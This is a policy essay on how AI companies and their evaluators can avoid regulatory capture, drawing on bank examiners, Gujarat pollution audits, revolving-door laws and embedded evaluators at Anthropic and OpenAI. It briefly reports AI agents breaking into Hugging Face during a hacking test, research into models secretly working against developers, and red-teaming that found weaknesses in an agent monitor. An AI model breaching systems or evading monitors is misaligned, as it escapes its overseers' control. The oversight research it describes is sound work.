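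Anthropic asked legislators to weaken SB 1047 before giving it qualified support, which is also hard to reconcile with a plan to exclude rivals. The company may have wanted to lower its own costs, but the changes helped every other developer too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades.

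A more plausible version of the charge concerns competition among large companies. Another expert suggested that a company might want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up. For example, a law requiring developers to publish safety plans would change little for a developer that already does so, but an equally large rival that has never written one would have to start. Anthropic would then have a commercial reason to support rules that it may also believe in. Those rules would harm the public only if the required work did too little for safety to justify its cost.

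The thresholds may also protect small companies less as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $25 million in four years. A law that relies only on the number of operations, as the FRONTIER Act does, would cover much smaller developers, while a revenue threshold would still exempt them. Congress could raise the limit as prices fall. If a large AI company lobbied against raising the limit, critics would have much better evidence that the company wanted to keep competitors out.

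## Evaluators inside the firm and auditors paid by it

An overseer who works inside a company sees more than a visitor does, but also spends every day with the people they have to judge. An auditor hired by the company has a reason to keep the client happy. Both arrangements now exist at AI companies and have a longer history elsewhere.

### Bank examiners at Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) supervises some of the country's largest banks and stations examiners inside them. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim could talk to anyone, on the understanding that the results would stay confidential. His team interviewed about two dozen employees.

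Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle was the institution's culture. According to ProPublica, examiners feared contradicting their bosses, who often watered down findings to reach a consensus. Some staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been slower to look for problems and insist on fixes. One supervisor told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim said senior officials asked him to remove this remark because it embarrassed them, and he refused.

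These people knew the institution well and had little to gain by criticizing it. But Beim collected opinions and did not compare strict examinations with lenient ones, so his report can't show how much the banks got away with. What he found fits Kwak's idea of cultural capture, though ordinary fear of one's boss would also explain much of it.

Beim urged the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who would speak up. The experts it hired included Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience helping banks follow the rules. She worked inside Goldman Sachs from November 2011 to May 2012 and concluded that the bank's conflict-of-interest policy was inadequate. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her when she wouldn't. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds", according to PBS.

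Segarra sued. Fortune's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that a judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the statute she relied on, without deciding whether her account was true. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio at work, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, and journalists broadcast excerpts in September 2014. In one, officials discuss a Goldman transaction that one of them calls "legal but shady" (WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*). Senator Sherrod Brown said the tapes confirmed that regulators were "too cozy" with the industry. The excerpts show officials doubting a deal and treating the bank gently, but journalists chose which parts to air, and a regulator has limited options when a transaction is legal.

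Goldman had not chosen Segarra, did not pay her and could not fire her. If her account is right, that independence from the bank was not enough, because her own superiors could overrule and dismiss her. She also had no right to publish what she found, so without the recordings the public would have had little evidence for judging her account.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to its pollution control board. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the board. The plant hires and pays the auditor.

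The system's formal rules were strict. Auditors needed a certificate, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

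The researchers worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 of the plants at random for the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
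- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. That let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

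Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut the share of false readings to about 6 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

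Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take money from the plant. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with repeat readings. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. Two engineers who sample the same wastewater should get nearly the same number, but two experts can disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is safe.

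### METR at Anthropic

Outside testers of AI models have usually worked with limited access, information and time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Pressure to improve these conditions grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

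On October 15 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing the redacted information. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the negotiations seem to have improved the terms.

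According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Anthropic therefore can't threaten METR's income. But the arrangement is voluntary, and METR can't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

METR has already criticized Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Five months later METR received more access than any other evaluator, so the review evidently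 did not end Anthropic's cooperation. It would be a harder test if METR reported that a model about to go on sale was unsafe.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to stationing examiners in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents.

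Bank examiners also have more legal power than METR. A bank has to admit them, and its regulator can order it to change. METR can only publish, although Segarra could not do that. METR's staff at Anthropic could also develop the deference that Beim described, since they share offices with people who have similar skills and often similar worries about AI. METR's managers work outside the company, which may help, but the New York Fed's managers also worked outside the banks.

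### Evaluators with other business at the company

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the best terms. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. Under those terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

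Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Levitt made the same argument about accounting firms that sold consulting to their audit clients. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it. Accenture would fail that test, though Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding.

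| | Chosen by | Paid by | Who can end the work | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner at Goldman Sachs | New York Fed | New York Fed | New York Fed | New York Fed |
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | The auditor, who reports to the plant and the board |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random draw | Central fund | Not the plant | The auditor, who reports to the plant and the board |
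| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funds | Anthropic or METR | METR, apart from limited redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Accenture | Accenture has fewer publication rights than METR |

### OpenAI's narrower version

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

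Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from Apollo's two planned reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

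The other agreements are narrower. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's safety tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has a strong reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it for billions.

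OpenAI also approves the members of some assessment teams and selects the employees they can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, for example to report an ignored warning, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

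Employees may be especially cautious because OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. As in Segarra's case, outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that would hurt the evaluators whatever the reason for the firings.

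In its defense, OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no accepted standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. It also has real secrets to protect from competitors. Even limited access can produce useful results. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. A short project with a specific target is well suited to finding flaws in a safeguard, but it is much less likely to reveal that managers knew about a flaw and did nothing.

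### The White House accord and the state laws

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It does not specify who pays the auditors, how much they see or whom they report to, so in practice each company can choose its auditor and negotiate the terms. Because the accord is voluntary, nobody would have the legal power to object if a signatory hired a sympathetic consultant for a brief review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already presents its agreements with four firms as support for its commitments under the accord.

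Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so companies covered by the law won't be able to choose to go without an auditor when relations become difficult. But Gujarat's plants were also legally required to have audits, and nearly a third of the readings were false while the plants chose and paid the auditors. To prevent this, a law has to require the audit and also set rules for how auditors are chosen and paid. It also has to give auditors a right to information, because an auditor who depends on the company's goodwill for documents can lose access by asking awkward questions.

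California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would make AI auditors register with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct by registered auditors. It would not itself require any audits, and companies would still hire their own auditors. Registration could keep out frauds and give the state a record of complaints. But Gujarat already had certification, and it did little good while the board wasn't checking the auditors' readings.

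An early 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits if its model later caused harm. Each organization would set its own terms of certification, including what developers had to disclose, and report each year to the legislature and the attorney general. A developer could leave or switch to another organization, but only the attorney general could revoke an organization's designation. This arrangement would give the public more information than a private audit does and give the state some control over the certifiers.

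Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. It also calls for governments and industry to make sure that evaluators have money and access. Publishing the review would improve on many current arrangements, but the developer would still pick the evaluator.

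A law could copy the Gujarat experiment more closely. If six companies each paid $10 million a year into a fund, an agency could spend the $60 million on evaluators and assign them itself, and no company could reduce its payment by getting a better report. The government's testing center could then repeat a random sample of the tests. This system would be harder to run than the one in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a few groups can evaluate frontier models, some of them specialize in one kind of risk, and two honest evaluators might reach different results. An agency could still assign evaluators with the right skills, even if the assignment were not completely random.

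### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield propose going beyond auditing to create a market in regulation. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents, and license private firms to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm, which would write detailed rules and enforce them. The government would oversee these firms and could suspend or revoke their licenses.

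The proposal addresses several weaknesses of public agencies. A private regulator could pay AI specialists far more than £145,000 a year, the cap on most salaries at the UK's AISI. It could change its rules within weeks when the technology changed, and Congress could not stop its work with an appropriations rider. If one private regulator were captured, only its clients would escape strict oversight, whereas capturing a single public agency lets the whole industry escape it.

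Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, which gives companies a reason to join. This protection also makes a lenient certifier more attractive to developers, because they would get the same protection for less work. People harmed by a badly supervised model might lose the chance to sue.

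Critics of both proposals worry that companies would shop for the most lenient regulator. Suppose a state licenses ten private regulators, and nine of them would refuse to approve a certain model. The developer would have a one-in-ten chance of approval if the state assigned a regulator at random, but would always get approval if it could choose and knew how each regulator behaves. The other nine would then lose business and have a reason to relax their standards. With only about five large developers as customers, a regulator could lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient because banks could choose among them.

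Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and punishing regulators that fall short. That could work for common accidents. If self-driving cars under one regulator crash twice as often as those under another, the difference will soon appear in the data. But it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5 percent and a lenient one allows 2 percent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 98 percent under the strict regulator and about 90 percent under the lenient one, so after five such years the government could hardly tell which regulator was stricter.

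The government could instead check the private regulators' work directly, as the college engineers did in Gujarat, for example by testing some of the models the regulators had approved. But then it would need its own experts and a legal right to access the models, both of which the American center lacks. Companies could also capture the agency that grants and revokes licenses.

Clark, Hadfield and Ball have connections to the people their proposals would affect. Clark co-founded Anthropic after working at OpenAI, Hadfield was a policy adviser to OpenAI, and Ball later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Clark's tie is the most direct, because Anthropic would choose among the private regulators that he wants the government to license. His work at AI companies may also have taught him how far public agencies lag behind them. The objection about lenient regulators would be just as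 strong if he had never worked at an AI company.

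## Safeguards: cooling-off periods, pay, funding and rotation

Agencies that depend on industry for expert staff have several ways to keep those staff impartial. They can restrict the jobs staff take after leaving, remove people from cases involving a former employer, raise pay, change who funds the agency, rotate inspectors, or let outsiders check the work. Economists have good data on some of these safeguards, but the case for others rests on little more than a plausible argument.

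### What US law forbids

Section 207 of the US criminal code restricts what officials can do after they leave government. They may never contact the government on someone else's behalf about a specific matter, such as a contract or a lawsuit, that they worked on personally. For two years, the same ban covers matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not contact their old agency on anyone else's behalf about any official business. Violations carry up to one year in prison, or up to five if willful.

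The one-year ban covers senior staff, and for most staff seniority depends on basic pay, with a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. The ban applied to only about 2 percent of the payroll records that Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao analyzed in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023). It also doesn't stop anyone from taking a job. A former SEC attorney under the ban who joins a defense firm can't write to the SEC or meet with its staff, but can advise colleagues who do. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* describes today's laws as focused on attempts to influence former colleagues. An evaluator who left the federal testing center for an AI company could therefore start helping the company prepare for the center's next test from their first day, as long as other employees handled communication with the center.

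Section 208 bars current government employees from working on a specific matter that would affect their own finances, those of their spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. *Revolving Doors*, a chapter in an online legal casebook, adds that professional rules in Washington in effect require law firms to screen former government lawyers from certain matters. AI companies could promise similar screening for the evaluators they hire.

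Section 208 does not cover a former employer in which the official has no remaining financial interest. Federal ethics regulations generally call for a one-year recusal in that case.

### What cooling-off laws have done

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compares electricity prices before and after states adopted revolving-door laws for the commissioners who set electricity rates. States adopted these laws at different times, which made the comparison possible. If commissioners had been favoring utilities in the hope of a job, prices should have fallen. Industrial customers paid 5 to 9 percent less in the first four years, but the difference then disappeared, and households and other businesses saw no clear change. The temporary drop may be smaller than it looks, because industrial prices in these states were already about 3 to 4 percent lower in the five years before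 the laws, though that earlier gap could be due to chance. Law and Long suggest that the drop disappeared because regulators eventually had to let utilities pass on higher costs, or because utilities found other ways to influence them.

The laws may also have driven people away. Among 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, the average tenure was 6.6 years, but those barred from later working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, also found less expertise among commissioners in states with these laws. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after such laws passed. Legislators do a different job from commissioners, but all three results are consistent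 with the laws making public office less attractive.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the federal pay threshold that triggers the one-year ban to test whether officials care about later jobs while still in office. In 33 of 166 agencies, unusually many people earned just under the threshold. About half of those who would otherwise have earned slightly more seem to have held their pay down, giving up as much as $6,400 a year by passing up promotions or accepting smaller raises. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2014, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

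After the ban reached the SEC, enforcement attorneys paid just above the pay threshold became more active than those just below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the attorneys grew stricter once an outside job was worth less to them, which supports the idea that regulators go easy on possible future employers. But the share of these attorneys who earned just under the threshold rose from 64 to 94 percent. The few who stayed above it may never have planned to leave, and they may have been stricter for other reasons.

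The same economists modeled the effects of other rules. They predicted that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent, partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay down. Doubling the cost of leniency to an official, for instance by making discovery more likely, would halve leniency and reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1 percent. The halving follows almost directly from the model's setup. An official chooses a level of leniency *l* that brings a benefit of *b* × *l* and has an expected cost of ½γ*l*², where γ measures how costly leniency is. The best choice is *l* = *b*/γ, so doubling γ halves *l*. The result doesn't show how much monitoring an agency would need to double γ, or what that would cost.

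Instead of a general ban, an AI body could require anyone who had led tests of a company's models in the past year to wait a year before joining that company, but let them join any other immediately. This targets the favoritism that the patent study found and leaves evaluators a reason to build a reputation. Recent knowledge also seems to be part of what firms pay for. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. The AI body might have to pay evaluators while they waited. If ten left in a year and each received $200,000, this would cost $2 million, a fifth of the American center's annual appropriation.

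### How long a recusal should last

A study of SEC accountants tests the effect of hiring from industry better than the small sample of SEC lawyers did. The accountants review companies' financial statements, and about three-quarters of them had ties to one of the four biggest audit firms. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, review teams caught errors 32 percent of the time when no member came from the company's audit firm, but only 16 to 19 percent of the time when a member had worked there. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) put the difference at about 30 percent in *Conflicted Regulators*, an earlier account of the research, so its exact size is uncertain.

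The tie was indirect, since reviewers were checking their old firm's clients. It mattered most in their first three to five years at the SEC. Yet the SEC seems to keep reviewers away from these cases only in their first year. A reviewer's chance of being assigned one rose from 3 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the second.

A longer recusal would be easy for a large agency, but an AI body could run out of specialists. Suppose it has 50 evaluators, six of them biology specialists, and eight of the 50 came from company A, including four of the biology specialists. If all eight stay out of tests of A's models, 42 evaluators remain, but only two biology specialists can check whether A's new model helps people make a pathogen.

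How many are left depends on the length of the recusal and the body's past hiring. Suppose two of the eight joined within the past year, three joined one to three years ago, two joined three to five years ago and one has been there longer. Of the four biologists, one joined within the past year, two joined one to three years ago and one joined three to five years ago. The last column shows the result if only two of the eight were biologists, one who joined one to three years ago and one who joined three to five years ago.

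| Recusal period | Evaluators who can test A's model | Biologists left if four of six came from A | Biologists left if two of six came from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 48 | 5 | 6 |
| Three years | 45 | 3 | 5 |
| Five years | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| Permanent | 42 | 2 | 4 |

A body that hires two biologists from each of three companies has four available for any test, even if each is permanently recused from tests of their former employer. The number of specialists from the same company therefore matters more than the total number from industry.

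In the SEC figures, a tie cuts the chance of catching an error by 40 to 50 percent. Recusal is therefore worthwhile unless it reduces the team's ability by a similar share, which losing four of six specialists might well do. These figures also come from checking accounts, which is quite different from testing a model. A compromise, which nobody seems to have tested, would be to let former employees suggest tests and explain how the company works, while other people decide which tests to run and what the results mean. Kubic and colleagues found that reviewers with ties often failed to ask about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong, so former employees should be able to add questions but not drop them.

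Recusal is harder to design when evaluators still own shares in a former employer. People who leave an AI company may keep stock that they cannot sell quickly because the company is private. If an evaluator holds $2 million of shares in company A and a bad test result would lower their price by 5 percent, reporting it would cost the evaluator $100,000. Some shares may also be unvested, meaning the evaluator does not own them yet. If A lets these shares keep vesting for three years after the evaluator leaves, a one-year recusal would end two years before the last shares vest. It would be safer to continue the recusal until all the shares have vested and the evaluator has sold them. The evaluator may also need to stay away from tests of A's rivals, because A's shares could rise if a competitor's model fails.

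Selling the shares would not remove every reason for leniency. Toynbee notes in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the SEC reviewers missed more errors even though they had no financial stake.

### Pay

Higher pay should help an agency recruit, keep experienced people and make jobs in industry less tempting. The best evidence on recruitment comes from outside regulation, from a Mexican government program that offered randomly chosen salaries for community development jobs. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and two colleagues found that the higher salary attracted more able applicants and led more people to accept the job.

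The evidence that higher pay helps retain regulators is less encouraging. Better-paid commissioners in Law and Long's sample did not stay noticeably longer, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The form of pay also matters. US financial regulators introduced performance pay at different times between 1981 and 2006, and *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2025) found that it increased voluntary departures by 43 to 57 percent.

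No government is likely to match what frontier AI companies pay, but a smaller raise could attract people who might otherwise work at a university. Raising the pay of 50 evaluators from $200,000 to $250,000 would cost $2.5 million a year, a quarter of the American center's appropriation. A raise could also push federal staff over the pay threshold for the one-year ban. The SEC received its exemption in 2003, while it was raising pay across the agency.

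### Fees from the industry

Fees paid by regulated firms can free an agency from annual fights over its budget, much as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding formula did. But fees become dangerous when a firm can switch to another regulator and pay its fees there instead.

Before the financial crisis, American lenders could choose their main federal regulator by choosing their charter. Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, switched its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007. According to the commission that investigated the crisis, an internal Countrywide paper had described that office as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve. Washington Mutual, the largest lender the office supervised, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. Senate investigators found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious problems at Washington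 Mutual over five years, but that the office rarely forced the bank to fix them. The bank collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history.

If an agency with 1,000 employees gets 15 percent of its fees from one firm, that firm's departure could eliminate 150 jobs. This gives the agency's managers a reason to be lenient even without a bribe or a job offer. Still, the fees may not explain all of the leniency, since the Federal Reserve did not depend on them and was also slow to restrict bad mortgages. Dodd-Frank later made it harder for troubled banks to switch regulators.

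The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also recovers most of its budget from the plants it regulates, but Congress decides how much it can spend, and plants can't choose another federal nuclear regulator. A fee on AI developers could work the same way. The law would set the amount, and developers would owe it whatever the tests found. With only five or six large developers, each would pay a bigger share of the regulator's budget than Washington Mutual did, so preventing them from choosing their tester would be especially important. A company could still withhold a model from one country, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

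Companies that pay fees may also expect quick approval. Von Knebel associates the fees drug companies pay the FDA with faster approvals and more withdrawals of drugs for safety reasons, but cites no source.

### Moving inspectors around

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They have offices there and can observe the work at any time without notice. The commission limits an assignment to about seven years to keep inspectors from growing too close to the plant's staff.

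No published study seems to compare shorter and longer assignments at nuclear plants. Related cases suggest that rotation does little on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep plant auditors honest, and a New York Fed supervisor saw capture within three weeks, which is too soon for any practical rotation to prevent it.

Rotation also wastes knowledge. If an evaluator needs six months to learn how a company builds and tests its models, that takes up a quarter of a two-year assignment but only an eighth of a four-year one. An evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic would also know OpenAI's secrets, so companies would want strict confidentiality rules. AI oversight bodies could overlap assignments so that one evaluator always knows the company well, and have evaluators keep records that their successors can use. Von Knebel warns that temporary staff exchanges can make an agency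 more dependent on industry if it doesn't retain what people learn.

### Giving outsiders a role

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed making public-interest groups a third party to regulation. A group would see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the firm, and be able to sue if the regulator didn't act. A firm that wanted a quiet favor would then have to win over the group as well. Kwak's theory of cultural capture also predicts that this would help prevent capture.

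The firm might capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the group's place. Such competition would matter in AI policy, where companies already fund some of the organizations that campaign on safety. A group with full access would also learn commercial secrets and dangerous technical details. A workable version might give a few cleared experts access to test results and a right to object publicly when an agency ignores a serious finding. The full proposal has had little direct testing.

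Companies can afford to participate, but most citizens' groups can't. The Canada Energy Regulator pays individuals and nonprofit groups outside the industry to prepare evidence and attend hearings, according to von Knebel. Two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they receive and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. Both practices would be cheap to copy, but von Knebel cites no evidence that they change decisions.

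Public comments can give an understaffed agency useful evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. This is some evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical detail, at least in public comments.

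The number of citations doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. Companies can also make their case in private meetings rather than in comments. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether comments changed the final rules, but they cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency could get more from comments by asking for specific evidence, such as failed attempts to reproduce a company's safety tests, and assigning someone to check it.

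### Inspectors general and a duty to publish

Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to Congress. Their access to internal records gives them an advantage over outside groups. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay shutting down for a safety inspection. Workers later discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general found that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The plant had resident inspectors, but their presence and rotation were not a sufficient safeguard.

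Inspectors general usually investigate after the damage is done, as happened at the Minerals Management Service. They also need protection from the people they investigate. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine why the AI testing center stopped publishing its assessments, but a president who objected could fire that inspector general too.

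A legal duty to publish would make it harder to suppress findings. Congress could require the center to release a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, and to explain the general reason for anything it left out. The inspector general could then compare a sample of the summaries with the full reports. OSHA's press releases show that publicity can change how employers behave, but whether a duty to publish makes the testers themselves stricter seems untested. It could make them more cautious if companies can still refuse to provide the next model. A duty to publish would therefore work best alongside a legal right to test.
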